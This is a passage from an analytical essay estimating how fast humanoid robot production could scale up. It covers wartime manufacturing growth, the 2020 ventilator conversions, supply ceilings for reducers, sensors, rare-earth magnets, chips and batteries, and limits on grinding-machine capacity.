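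| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After ÷ before | Years from 16,000 to a billion at the later rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 11 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 17 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 7 |
| Small drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 40 |
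| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 21 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that comparable shocks speed up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The fighters, both tank programs and the shells fall within this range. Rubber, where the United States was building an industry from almost nothing, and drones, where the change was small, fall outside it. The drone figure is odd, since Ukraine's output grew to over two million a year. However, it is labeled as world production, so output elsewhere may obscure the Ukrainian surge.

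They multiply this range by a product's current annual growth. Output of robot dogs doubles every ten months, or grows about 2.3-fold a year. A shock would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, or a doubling every five to eight months by their rounding. For humanoids, they assume that growth slows to a doubling every nine months and that output is about 200,000 a year when the shock arrives at the end of 2027. After three years of faster growth, output would be 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. If growth continued at the same pace, output would reach a billion a year five to seven years after the shock. Their estimate based on factory construction and parts supply is lower.

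The result depends on a growth rate that Denain and Rivière themselves call probably anomalous. A more cautious method uses the wartime multipliers directly, without multiplying them by the present growth of humanoids. Going from the 16,000 humanoids of 2025 to a billion a year means multiplying output by 62,500:

years = ln(62,500) ÷ ln(yearly multiplier)

If robot production grew 2.8-fold a year, as fighter production did, reaching a billion robots would take 10.7 years. At synthetic rubber's 4.65-fold a year, it would take 7.2. Starting from the roughly 50,000 humanoids expected for 2026 would save about a year. None of these cases reaches a billion within five years.

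### Kokotajlo's tenfold a year

Kokotajlo guessed that production could grow much faster. Replying to Todd, he imagined a world without superintelligent AI in which everyone treated humanoids as the key to winning a war. He thought output could then grow about tenfold a year, from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years. He based this on a quick look at combat-aircraft figures, which he took to show a tenfold rise over one or two years and then closer to a doubling each year.

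Those figures don't support five tenfold years in a row. Two years of tenfold growth would raise output from 10,000 to a million, and doubling every year after that would take another ten years to reach a billion. Todd replied that five such years sounded like a lot and that the war effort had not quite achieved it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*, American factories built 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944. That is a 105-fold rise in five years, or about 2.5-fold a year, far short of the 100,000-fold rise that five tenfold years would produce.

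Growth in the best single year comes closer to Kokotajlo's estimate. *The Production Record* implies that about 6,000 military planes were produced in 1940, more than six times as many as in 1939. From 1940 to 1944, the number of planes produced only doubled each year on average, though output by weight grew 2.6-fold a year because the planes were getting bigger. Kokotajlo is therefore roughly right about the first year and too optimistic about the next four.

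### Growth rates or switched plants

Kokotajlo could object that growth rates are the wrong test because they depend heavily on the starting level. If American factories had built 92 warplanes in 1939 and the same 96,318 in 1944, output would have grown about 4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, though every wartime factory would have done the same work. Humanoid output in 2025 was similarly tiny compared with what car plants could make, so the number of years it takes to grow 62,500-fold from 16,000 is a poor guide to how quickly those plants could switch.

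By 1944 the armed forces had nearly all the planes they needed, the government was cutting orders, and many plants were running below capacity. Average growth over the whole war therefore understates how fast production could have grown if demand had been unlimited, as it might be for robots.

A better test of the conversion argument is how long a large block of capacity takes to switch and how much it then produces. Suppose half the world's car plants started converting at once, each took the wartime 23 months, and each then made one robot for every car it used to make. If the parts arrived, the industry would reach about 40 million robots a year in two years. Growth alone would take five to eight years to reach that number at the multipliers for rubber and fighters. Conversion would save several years in that case, which is the strongest point in the forecasters' favor.

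But the wartime growth rates already include conversions. American tank output grew 4.47-fold a year while car companies were turning their plants and managers over to tank production, with help that robot makers might not have. The slowest steps were getting special machinery, trained managers and unfamiliar parts, and these set the pace whether or not a factory building was available. Growth rates measured from a small base reflect these delays, while the two-year calculation covers only the plant itself.

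Wartime output by weight gives another reason for caution. By Gropman's figures, American companies made 4.7 million cars in 1937. If the cars averaged 1,400 kg, they weighed about 6.6 billion kg. At the peak in 1944, the country made about 0.5 billion kg of aircraft, or 8% as much. The carmakers were also making engines, trucks, tanks and guns, so the 8% doesn't measure how efficiently they converted. Still, a huge national effort, mostly in purpose-built plants, produced a far smaller weight of aircraft than the car industry had produced in cars before the war. This is because an aircraft, like a humanoid robot, takes much more work per kilogram than a car.

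The aircraft industry became much more productive as it grew. *The Production Record* estimates that output by weight rose 45-fold between 1940 and 1944, while floor space rose perhaps 12-fold and the workforce perhaps 16-fold, so each square foot produced almost four times as much. At Boeing's Seattle plant, the labor needed for a B-17 airframe fell from 35,400 hours to 18,600 during 1943 alone. If robot plants improved as much, output would rise from 40 million a year to about 150 million after roughly four years of practice. That is within the range of the conversion argument, but well short of Todd's billion.

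It is less clear whether owners would convert as readily. Denain and Rivière note that demand for robots that could replace workers might be far larger than in any of their cases, but that wartime governments could order whole industries to convert. Todd thinks the very high profit margins he expects would be a strong incentive, though coordination was probably better in the war. The carmakers' behavior in 1940 and 1941 supports him on coordination, since they wouldn't convert until the government stopped everyone from making cars. But they were offered modest profits, and a company that could sell robots for many times their cost would probably not wait for its competitors.

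### Ventilators in 2020

The pandemic led to a small peacetime conversion. In spring 2020 the US government feared a shortage of ventilators, and two carmakers agreed to build them. General Motors worked with Ventec, a small ventilator company, and Ford worked with GE Healthcare on a design licensed from Airon, a Florida firm.

| Companies | Planned | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors and Ventec | 30,000 by the end of August 2020 | 30,000 by about the end of August |
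| Ford and GE Healthcare | 50,000 by early July 2020 | 50,000 by about the end of August |

In 2020, General Motors shipped its first ventilators about a month after it began talks with the ventilator maker Ventec. Ford built a ventilator designed by Airon, which had been making about three a day. Ford averaged roughly 2,600 a week between late April and the end of August, more than a hundred times Airon's rate but well short of the 7,200 a week it had planned. It finished about eight weeks late on a job it had expected to take a little over three months.

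General Motors built ventilators in an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, and Ford built them in a parts plant near Ypsilanti, not far from Willow Run. Neither company converted a car assembly line. The pandemic kept their car factories closed until mid-May, so at first they gave up no sales and had trained workers with nothing else to do. As in the war, the government placed the orders in advance and bought every machine.

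The case shows that a big manufacturer can take over a small company's design and raise output a hundredfold in months. The early stage of a robot conversion would need something similar, with a robot maker supplying a working design and a carmaker supplying people and purchasing power. But a ventilator is a box of valves, tubes and electronics that workers can assemble on benches, with no heavy joints to machine. Ford even chose a simple model that runs on air pressure without electricity. The 80,000 ventilators were also a one-time order, so neither company had to keep up the pace for years.

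## Which robot parts would run out first

A basic humanoid has a couple of dozen heavy joints, and factories make few of the gears used in them. Denain and Rivière compare the parts each robot needs with what factories already make, to find which would run out first if robot makers tried to build humanoids in huge numbers.

### Component ceilings

A component ceiling is the number of robots a year that the world's present output of one part could supply:

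component ceiling = world output of the part per year ÷ number of that part in each robot

Denain and Rivière calculate how many humanoids of low to medium complexity could be built each year from the world's output of each type of reducer. Each robot has six planetary reducers, and factories make about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots. It also has four cycloidal reducers, and the yearly output of about 2 million is again enough for 500,000. The output of strain wave gears is about 12 million, which they calculate is enough for 1 million robots, so each robot must need twelve. That makes 22 reducers per robot, near the low end of the 20 to 40 they consider typical.

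The part with the lowest ceiling limits robot production. The table gives their figures as of April 2026. The last column divides 100 million, the low end of the conversion argument's range, by each part's ceiling.

| Part | Humanoids a year that today's output could supply | Multiple of today's output for 100 million humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 200 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 200 |
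| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 100 |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 80 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 80 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 67 |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 40 |
| Lead screws | 2.5 million | 40 |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 27 |
| Servo motors | about 4.5 million | 22 |

Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are not close to running out. Denain and Rivière think factories could easily supply these parts for ten or even a hundred times as many robots as they do now. A hundredfold increase would still mean only 1.6 million humanoids a year. If each robot has 100 bearings, which is a guess, 100 million robots would need 10 billion. The world makes tens of billions, so the supply of bearings would start to matter at that scale.

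The real ceilings would be lower than those in the table because other buyers want the same parts. Factory arms use cycloidal and strain wave reducers, and machine tools use ball screws. Some of the parts also wouldn't fit a humanoid. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* gives the example of linear guides, the rails that keep a sliding part straight. Large companies make plenty of them, but fewer can supply the compact, durable versions that humanoids need.

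Denain and Rivière say their output figures for servo motors, roller screws, torque sensors and encoders are probably lower bounds, because manufacturers publish little. If the world makes three times as many roller screws as they estimate, the ceiling for that part is 4.5 million humanoids, and 100 million would still take 22 times that output. The number of parts per robot is also uncertain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told the US government that estimating demand for robot parts is "nearly impossible" without a standard bill of materials, the list of parts in a product.

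The world will probably build about 50,000 humanoids in 2026, and the supply of even the scarcest part would be enough for ten times that many. Planned assembly lines would need more. At the reference design's six planetary reducers per robot, Tesla's line in Fremont would need 6 million a year at full speed, twice what the world makes. The line planned for Texas would need 60 million. Optimus may use a different mix of gears, and McKinsey notes that Tesla designs its own gearboxes. But Tesla would still have to find or build the machines to make them.

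### How reducers and roller screws work

A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 slows a motor's 3,000 turns a minute to the 30 that a robot's elbow might need. Without friction, it would also multiply the turning force by 100.

In a planetary reducer, the motor turns a small central gear called the sun. Three or more planet gears mesh with both the sun and a fixed toothed ring around them. As the sun turns, the planets roll around the inside of the ring, and the frame that holds them turns slowly and drives the joint. With 18 teeth on the sun and 72 on the ring, the frame turns once for every five turns of the motor (1 + 72/18). Two such stages in a row give a 25-to-1 reduction. Several planets share the load, so a compact gearbox can move a heavy leg.

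In a cycloidal reducer, the motor turns an off-centre shaft, which makes a disc wobble inside a ring of fixed pins. The disc's wavy edge has one fewer lobe than there are pins, so each turn of the motor shifts the disc back by one lobe. With 40 pins and 39 lobes, the joint turns once for every 39 turns of the motor. Many lobes press against pins at once, so the reducer can take blows that might break an ordinary gear tooth.

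A strain wave reducer, also called a harmonic drive, reduces a motor's speed by bending a thin steel cup with teeth around its outer edge. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup. The plug stretches the cup into an oval, which pushes its teeth into a rigid toothed ring at two opposite points. As the plug turns, those two points travel around the ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, the cup falls back by two teeth with each turn of the motor, which gives a ratio of 100 to 1 in one flat stage. The reducer has almost no play because many teeth mesh at once.

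These parts need fine grinding mainly to limit play, the small gap that lets one gear move before it pushes the next. Suppose the teeth in a robot's shoulder sit 30 mm from the joint's axis and have a gap of 10 micrometres between them. If the hand is 600 mm from the axis, twenty times as far, it can move by 0.2 mm. A gap of 100 micrometres would let it move 2 mm. Play in the elbow and wrist adds to the error. The teeth also knock together and wear whenever a joint changes direction.

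Gear makers harden the steel to make it last, but heating and cooling it warps the teeth slightly. So they cut the teeth roughly, harden the part, and then grind off the last few hundredths of a millimetre, which is slow. In a cycloidal reducer, a lobe that stands a few micrometres too high carries load that its neighbours should share.

The thin cup in a strain wave reducer can also crack, because it bends twice with each turn of the motor. At 3,000 turns a minute it bends 360,000 times an hour. A robot that averaged a tenth of that speed, day and night, would bend each cup almost a billion times in three years. A scratch or flaw in the steel can grow into a crack long before then.

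A roller screw gets its straight push from a threaded shaft that runs through a nut, with threaded rollers between them. As the shaft turns, the rollers turn and circle around it, and the nut moves along. The force, ignoring friction, is

force = 2π × motor torque ÷ distance moved per turn

A roller screw turns a motor's rotation into a straight push. If the screw advances 5 mm per turn, a motor that delivers 2 newton-metres pushes with about 2,500 newtons, roughly the weight of 250 kg. A ball screw works the same way but uses steel balls instead of rollers. Rollers touch the thread in many more places, so a roller screw of the same size can carry several times the load, according to *Industry Chain Topic*, an anonymous guide to robot suppliers. The rollers share the load evenly only if their threads match to within micrometres. The thread inside the nut is especially hard to make because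 the grinding wheel has to fit in the hole.

### A hundred million humanoids a year

At six per robot, 100 million humanoids would need 600 million planetary reducers. That is 200 times the roughly 3 million made today, or between seven and eight doublings of output. The robots would also need 400 million cycloidal reducers and 1.2 billion strain wave gears.

These numbers are large for robot suppliers, but car suppliers already work at that scale. If each vehicle has five gear sets, as guessed earlier, the car industry makes about 450 million a year. Car gears are usually less precise, so their makers would need better grinding machines and measuring equipment. Still, the industry knows how to cut and harden steel gears by the hundred million, so 600 million seems less far-fetched than a factor of 200 suggests.

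McKinsey considers strain wave gears more likely to run short than cycloidal reducers, because few companies make them and the tolerances are tighter. Cycloidal reducers also have wider industrial uses and are easier to make in volume. Denain and Rivière, however, put strain wave gears a little further from their ceiling than cycloidal reducers. Those ceilings reflect today's output, while McKinsey is judging how easily production could grow.

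Sensors come next. A torque sensor measures how much a stiff piece of metal bends under load. McKinsey worries most about six-axis sensors, which measure force and twist in three directions each and usually sit in the wrist or ankle. Makers have to calibrate each one precisely, with little automation, and the car industry provides hardly any spare capacity. A robot can do without some of its torque sensors. In joints with little gearing, the controller can estimate the load from the current the motor draws, but friction makes that estimate much less accurate at high gear ratios.

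### Dexterous hands

The ceilings assume fairly simple hands. Denain and Rivière say that very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot, or more. They count 50 actuators in each Optimus hand, but McKinsey lists 28 in the body and 50 in the "hands", which seems more likely to mean 50 for the pair.

Optimus seems more likely to have 78 actuators than about 130, since most competing hands have only 21 to 23 independent movements each. At 78 actuators per robot, the world's small car motors would be enough for 29 to 46 million such robots a year, instead of 17 to 28 million.

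Either way, hands could lower the ceilings a lot. If every finger joint had its own gear, a humanoid with 50 finger actuators would need 62 strain wave gears instead of the 12 in its body, and today's output would supply about 190,000 humanoids a year. With 100 finger actuators, it would supply about 107,000. Strain wave gears would then run out before planetary or cycloidal ones. Denain and Rivière point out that finger gears are much smaller than those for other joints, so the factories that make strain wave gears now might not help much.

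This is probably too pessimistic. A finger carries only a small load, so designers can use cheap miniature gears and accept some play, or put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cords. Those choices make hands easier to supply but harder to control precisely.

Replacing worn-out hands would increase the need further, because the ceilings count only the parts that go into new robots. If a robot lasts three years and each pair of hands lasts one, the robot will use three pairs, or 150 finger actuators at the lower count. A working fleet of 300 million robots would then need 300 million pairs of hands a year, even if only 100 million of them went into new robots.

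Tesla's trouble with the hands of Optimus is a design and quality problem, and it appeared long before world supply of any part ran out. In October 2026, Teslarati still called the hands the toughest part of the design.

### Robots that need fewer scarce parts

Makers could replace hands with simple grippers wherever those are enough. A two-finger gripper needs one motor. Denain and Rivière cite Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots and has done high-precision tasks with such grippers.

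Replacing legs with wheels would save the most gears in heavy joints. A walking robot typically has six joints in each leg, while a wheeled base needs only a few drive motors and perhaps a lifting column. If all six planetary reducers in the reference design are in the legs, a wheeled version wouldn't need any. But production would still be limited to 500,000 robots, because each would still have four cycloidal reducers. If designers replaced those one for one with strain wave gears, each robot would need 16 strain wave gears. Today's output of those gears would then set the limit, at 750,000 robots, or 50% more.

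Changing the joint itself can save more. Ignoring friction, a joint that must deliver 100 newton-metres needs either a 1 newton-metre motor with a 100-to-1 reducer or a 10 newton-metre motor with a 10-to-1 reducer. The second arrangement, called a quasi-direct drive, needs a bigger motor with stronger magnets, but its gearbox is simpler and cheaper.

Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, writes in *The robot boom has a magnet problem* that Chinese humanoids tend to use quasi-direct drives, while Western ones tend to use high-ratio strain wave gears. He attributes the difference to what is cheap in each place, as Chinese companies have good access to magnets and can save money on reducers. He also argues, citing a paper he wrote with a colleague, that precision reducers do not hold back Western robot makers. That may be true at the few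 thousand robots a year they build now, but it wouldn't be true of a plant meant to build a million robots with high-ratio gears.

If every maker switched to quasi-direct drives, the strain wave ceiling would matter much less. The robots would need more magnets.

### Rare-earth magnets

Compact, powerful motors use magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium and the similar element praseodymium, together written NdPr, make the magnet strong. Several countries mine and refine these two light rare earths. Magnets weaken when hot, so makers add a little dysprosium or terbium, two heavy rare earths that come almost entirely from China and places closely tied to its industry.

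Alden reports published estimates of 2 to 4.5 kg of these magnets per humanoid, with quasi-direct drives at the high end. Pacific Forum gives at least 3.5 kg for Optimus. Using a US Department of Energy table, Alden calculates that a kilogram of a medium heat-resistant grade contains 28 grams of dysprosium and 272 grams of NdPr, while a second grade contains 42 and 258. Makers can often halve the dysprosium by concentrating it at the edges of the crystal grains, where it is most effective, and Alden assumes that they replace the rest with NdPr. After this substitution, an even mix of the two grades has 17.5 grams of dysprosium and about 280 grams of NdPr per kilogram.

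A humanoid therefore needs 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium and 0.57 to 1.3 kg of NdPr. Alden puts 2024 sales at about 87 million kg of NdPr. For heavy rare earths he uses 4.7 million kg, after counting each kilogram of terbium as 2.5 of dysprosium because it protects the magnet that much better. Dividing these totals by the need per robot gives the magnet ceilings:

| Magnet input | Low magnet use (2 kg) | Middle | High magnet use (4.5 kg) |
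|---|---|---|---|
| NdPr | 153 million humanoids | 95 million | 67 million |
| Dysprosium or terbium | 134 million humanoids | 82 million | 59 million |

Even the lowest figure for magnets is over a hundred times the ceiling for planetary reducers, so magnets would not run out first worldwide. But they would limit output at the scale of the conversion argument, because a billion humanoids a year would need about eleven times the NdPr sold in 2024. The heavy rare-earth figure is less certain because robot makers don't publish their magnet grades. Alden estimates that using the next grade up or down would change the figure by as much as half.

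Electric cars use the same material. Alden calculates that the 21 million electric vehicles sold in 2025 contained about 30 million kg of magnets, in grades that withstand more heat than a robot's magnets need to. Those magnets used about 31% of the world's heavy rare earths, enough for 26 million humanoids. If plants built robots instead of electric cars, the heavy rare earths in those magnets, dysprosium and terbium, would become available. But the total weight of magnets would be enough for only about nine million robots, because an average electric car contains less than half as much magnet material as a humanoid.

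### China's export controls

Access to magnets has mattered much more to robot makers outside China than total world supply. McKinsey estimates that China does about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of its magnet processing and refining. In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium.

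Musk told investors that month that the "magnet issue" had affected Optimus because its arm actuators use permanent magnets (Adamas Intelligence, *Musk on rare earth export restrictions*, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025) reported that exporters expected weeks of delay. McKenna (2025), in Fortune, suggested that Tesla might wait six months or more for a licence.

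The 5,000 robots Tesla hoped to build in 2025 would have used 3.5 kg of magnets each. That is 17.5 tonnes in total, less than a thousandth of what electric cars use. A rule requiring a permit for each magnet shipment still held up production, though Tesla probably lost more time that year to redesigning the robot.

China announced much wider rare earth controls in October 2025 and suspended them the next month, after President Trump met President Xi. In November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licence requirements are still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and they cover the heavy rare earths that robot motors need. In October 2026 Tesla still listed magnet supply from China as an unsolved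 problem, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии*.

Alden estimates that refiners outside China produce about 7.8 million kg of NdPr a year, enough for 8.7 million humanoids if all of it went into robots. Mines outside China and Myanmar produce about twice as much NdPr. China does not restrict exports of refined NdPr, so for now heavy rare earths are the bigger risk. If China tightened its controls, its own robot makers, which already ship nearly all the world's humanoids, could keep producing while Western plants waited for supplies. Even more assembly might then move to China, regardless of which country had more car plants to convert.

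Designers can use fewer rare-earth magnets, but the alternatives have drawbacks. Motors with ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, are about 30% heavier for the same torque. Alden thinks they could work in most joints but not in the small ones in hands. Hands hold only a modest share of a robot's magnets, so this could save a lot of rare earths. Motors with no permanent magnets suit cars better than robots, because a robot's joints often have to hold still under load, and these motors would draw current and heat up the whole time. Higher gear ratios allow smaller magnets, but they bring back the need for precision reducers.

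### Onboard chips

It is hard to estimate how many robots the chip supply could support, because robots could use very different amounts of computing. McKinsey doesn't expect a shortage of the chips themselves. Most makers buy ready-made AI modules, usually from Nvidia's Jetson line, and combine them with controllers meant for cars and factory machines. The difficulty is getting the modules and controllers to work together safely while directing 20 to 40 joints, which often need instructions a thousand times a second.

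That describes an industry making tens of thousands of robots. At 100 million a year, the number of advanced chips would matter. If each robot's main processor had four times the silicon area of a phone's, which is a guess, 100 million robots would use as much advanced silicon as 400 million phones, a third of the 1.2 billion made each year. A billion robots would need more than three times the silicon area of all phone processors. Chip factories could perhaps supply 100 million robots by displacing other products, but a billion would need a great deal of new capacity.

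A robot could instead get much of its intelligence from a server in the same building. One server could run several robots and keep working while any of them charged. Todd estimated that AI for one robot might cost up to $10 an hour at early 2025 prices, and expected that cost to become negligible within six years as software got more efficient. But the servers need the same kinds of chip that AI companies buy for their data centres. A commenter in the LessWrong thread expected this competition to hurt robot makers. If AI that can direct physical work is also doing most office work and research, its owners might earn more per chip from those uses, at least until robots become so scarce that running them earns more.

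### Lithium and batteries

A billion robots a year would need a little over one extra year of today's lithium supply for their batteries, not ten times current production, as a suggestion Todd passed on in the same thread had it. Live in the Future, a website that cites the market researcher TrendForce, gives an average battery of 2.3 kWh per humanoid, or 2.3 billion kWh for a billion robots. Denain and Rivière put the world's annual battery output at 2 billion kWh, and batteries take most of the world's lithium.

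For the claim to hold, each robot would need a battery of about 20 kWh. Todd gives Optimus's power use as 0.3 kW, so a battery that size would run it for 67 hours. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the battery would weigh 100 kg, more than the entire 80 kg robot in his estimate.

Counting replacement batteries closes part of the gap. A robot that works around the clock at 0.3 kW uses 7.2 kWh a day, about three full charges of a 2.3 kWh battery, or roughly 3,400 charges over three years. A battery could plausibly last 2,000 charges, depending on its type, in which case each robot would need two. That would raise demand to 4.6 billion kWh, or 2.3 times current output. Robots that draw more power when they lift and carry would need more batteries, but it is difficult to reach ten times current output without assuming very short battery lives.

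Batteries would still be a serious constraint at a billion robots, though converting electric-car plants would free some of today's battery output. If the batteries in the roughly 22 million electric cars built in 2025 averaged 50 kWh, they totaled about 1.1 billion kWh, enough for nearly 480 million humanoids with one battery each. Western makers face a further risk because the controls that China has suspended until January also cover some lithium-battery and graphite materials, according to Global Rift. China has separately paused its stricter reviews of graphite exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

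## How fast parts suppliers could expand

The world now makes enough planetary and cycloidal reducers for the joints of about 500,000 humanoids a year. A converted car plant can build only as many robots as it has joints for, so conversion is useful only if joint makers can also expand or convert.

### One joint, traced back to the mine

In the car industry, a tier 1 supplier sells the carmaker a whole system, such as the brakes. It also helps design the system and takes responsibility for its quality, according to *谁在成为人形机器人的Tier 1？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

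A robot's hip joint can come through similar layers. Power Transmission Engineering's *Schaeffler presents planetary gear actuator for humanoid robots* describes a joint that combines a two-stage planetary gearbox, a motor, an encoder and a controller in one unit. Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, builds all of it. A firm that bought in the parts would depend on suppliers like these:

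| Layer | Firm | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Joint-module maker | The finished, tested joint |
| Tier 2 | Makers of gears, bearings and motors | Reducer, bearings, motor |
| Tier 3 | Steelmaker, magnet maker | Bearing steel, magnets |
| Tier 4 | Alloy maker, rare-earth refiner | Magnet alloy and the metals in it |
| Outside the tiers | Grinding-machine maker | Machines that finish gears, bearings and screws |

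Bearing steel is very hard and has few of the impurities where cracks tend to start. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Market Growth 2026-2032* lists Voestalpine, Nippon Steel and Timken as typical suppliers of the steels in roller screws. For the magnets, an alloy maker melts the rare earths with iron and boron. A magnet maker grinds the alloy to powder, presses it in a magnetic field and bakes it solid.

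Grinding-machine makers do not sell any part of the robot. Gear makers need steel every week, but they buy grinding machines only to replace old ones or to expand.

Humanoid makers don't yet have recognised tier 1 suppliers. 虎嗅网 describes robot companies choosing their own motors, reducers, encoders and force sensors, then fitting and calibrating them. This works for a few prototypes but is hardly workable for thousands of robots, partly because a joint with an excellent motor can still fail under constant stops and shocks. McKinsey also finds no equivalent of an engine supplier for robot joints, so each leading project designs its own joints.

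### Why a shortage of machine tools would delay every tier

Gear, screw and bearing makers all use grinding machines, as do the shops that make dies and fixtures and the companies that build grinding machines. Grinding machines contain ball screws, bearings and linear guides, which humanoids also need. If grinding machines ran short, all these firms would have to wait at the same time.

A sudden expansion also multiplies machine orders far more than it multiplies output. Suppose a gear maker has 1,000 grinding machines that last ten years each, so it normally buys 100 a year. To double its output in one year it must buy 1,100, eleven times its usual order. In general,

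machine orders ÷ normal orders = 1 + growth per year × machine life in years

where growth of 100% a year counts as 1.

Machine-tool makers could cope at first. If robot gear makers place 2% of all orders for grinding machines, an elevenfold rise in their orders adds only 20% to the total. Waiting lists would get long once robots accounted for a large share of orders. Machine-tool makers also know that orders will collapse when growth stops, as they did for American toolmakers in 1943, so they may be slow to build new factories.

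Grinding the reducer gears for 100 million humanoids in one year might take roughly 42,000 machines. The robots would need 600 million reducers, and a single-stage planetary reducer has at least five gears: the sun, three planets and the ring. If each gear takes five minutes to grind, the work comes to 250 million machine-hours, or about 6,000 hours for each machine. At $500,000 each, the machines would cost $21 billion, about 1% of the car industry's yearly revenue. The grinding time and the price are both guesses.

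The limit would therefore be the supply of grinding machines rather than money. *Sinew*, an essay on robot supply chains in the newsletter The Body Problem, puts US production of precision grinding machines at about $1.1 billion a year. At that rate, American makers would need 19 years to build the machines for planetary reducers alone. German, Japanese, Taiwanese and Chinese makers would share the work, but strain wave gears and screws would need machines too.

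Roller screws may hit this limit first. In a report on the robot supply chain, Humanoid.guide (2026) expects thread grinding to limit capacity through 2027 and 2028. It estimates that roller screws make up about 20% of the cost of a robot's parts, more than any other component.

Frequent design changes waste some of the existing machine time. ITES China, a manufacturing trade fair, describes workshops that make 50 joints of one type today, 30 brackets tomorrow and 20 connectors the day after. If a machine takes two hours to set up and five minutes per part, a batch of 50 takes just over six hours, about a third of it set-up. In a batch of 5,000, the set-up time would be negligible, so the same machine would produce about 50% more. Robot makers could get this gain by freezing their designs.

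Demand from AI adds to the competition for parts. In January 2026 the Japanese parts maker MISUMI invested 2 billion yen in more capacity for positioning stages, which go into the machines that make optical parts for data centres. Orders have since exceeded the company's expectations, according to its press release, carried by Ubergizmo. MISUMI also expects demand from humanoids to grow.

### The case for a slow expansion

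The commenter on Todd's post who expected a 20-year scale-up argued that cars are the wrong comparison for humanoids. They thought the closest products were medical robots and the chambers used in chip-making, which cost about $3 million each and are still built by hand.

The comparison looks too pessimistic for most of the robot. McKinsey estimates that a humanoid's parts cost $30,000 to $150,000, which is 1% to 5% of $3 million. Companies also no longer build humanoids one at a time in laboratories. AgiBot doubled its total from 5,000 robots to 10,000 in three months, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*.

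It fits hands and long-lasting joints better. Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *70.000 Dollar für eine Hand* reports a study by Fraunhofer IPA, a German production-research institute, and the consultancy P3. They found that a robot hand with 24 joints costs more than $70,000, or about $2,900 per joint, and that high-quality drives cost ten times as much as simple ones. Sebastian Reitelshöfer, a robotics researcher at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, adds that key parts of some models can wear out within weeks under heavy load. Some of the robots being built today may therefore be unable to do a factory job for long.

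McKinsey makes a more careful case for slow growth. It argues that strain wave gears are harder to scale up than electronics because each new line needs its own tooling and measuring equipment. Customers put the gears through long qualification tests before accepting them. Roller screws come from only a few firms, have long delivery times and are hard to replace.

McKinsey also describes a vicious circle in which suppliers won't build dedicated lines while robot makers order so few parts, and the parts stay expensive without those lines. CSET reports that robots alone rarely bring in enough orders to support a separate business, so nearly all suppliers also serve industries such as cars and aerospace. If those industries ordered more, the suppliers would probably serve them first.

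Forecasts have also made parts suppliers cautious about expanding. In May 2025 an analyst from the research firm Interact Analysis told gear makers that annual humanoid sales would reach the tens of thousands by 2032, according to Gear Technology's *Emerging Technologies in Transition*. Sales reached that level in 2026, so a gear maker that had planned around the forecast would have built too little capacity. However, 虎嗅网 reports that plants able to make ten thousand robots a year have not yet won steady orders, so a gear maker that expanded early may have idle machines now.

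Suppliers would lose most of this caution if a robot could do any factory job, as in the conversion argument. Such a robot would bring in as many orders as they could handle, and buyers could pay for the suppliers' new machines in advance, as governments did in the Second World War. Suppliers would still need time to get the machines, pass the qualification tests and learn to make the parts well.

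The last of these involves tacit know-how, skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. A good grinding team knows how much a batch of steel will warp in the furnace and can tell when a wheel is getting dull. Gasgoo quotes an industry figure named Sun as saying in 2026 that a joint maker starting from zero would be far behind, because customers keep raising their standards and the leading makers keep improving.

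Good AI could probably shorten this learning a lot. It could compare measurements from thousands of machines and pass on what worked in one plant to all the others by the next shift. But much of the experience it needs isn't written down, so it would first have to gather it by cutting real metal. CSET notes that finding out why a part failed in use is slow and expensive. AI could speed up the analysis more easily than the wait for the part to fail.

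### Epoch AI's reply

Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to grow quickly once there is demand. Reducers can be made to micrometre tolerances without the clean rooms that chips need. Chinese gear makers are investing heavily and accepting low margins, as Chinese solar panel and battery makers did. These companies are in the same industrial areas as their suppliers and customers, so they can test and change a part much faster than their more scattered Japanese competitors.

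Denain and Rivière treat a doubling of reducer output by 2028 and a fourfold rise by 2030 as reasonable minimums, in line with current expansion plans. That would be enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If a demand shock came at the end of 2027, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase by the end of 2030 is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million. They assume ordinary human managers and engineers run the expansion, and they expect the parts shortage to start easing only after the first year or so.

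The table shows how long suppliers would take, at different growth rates, to raise planetary reducer output 200-fold, the increase needed to build 100 million humanoids a year.

| Basis | Growth in output per year | Years to 200 times today's output |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's minimum for large companies | 1.3-fold | 20 |
| Denain and Rivière's minimum (fourfold from 2026 to 2030) | 1.4-fold | 15 |
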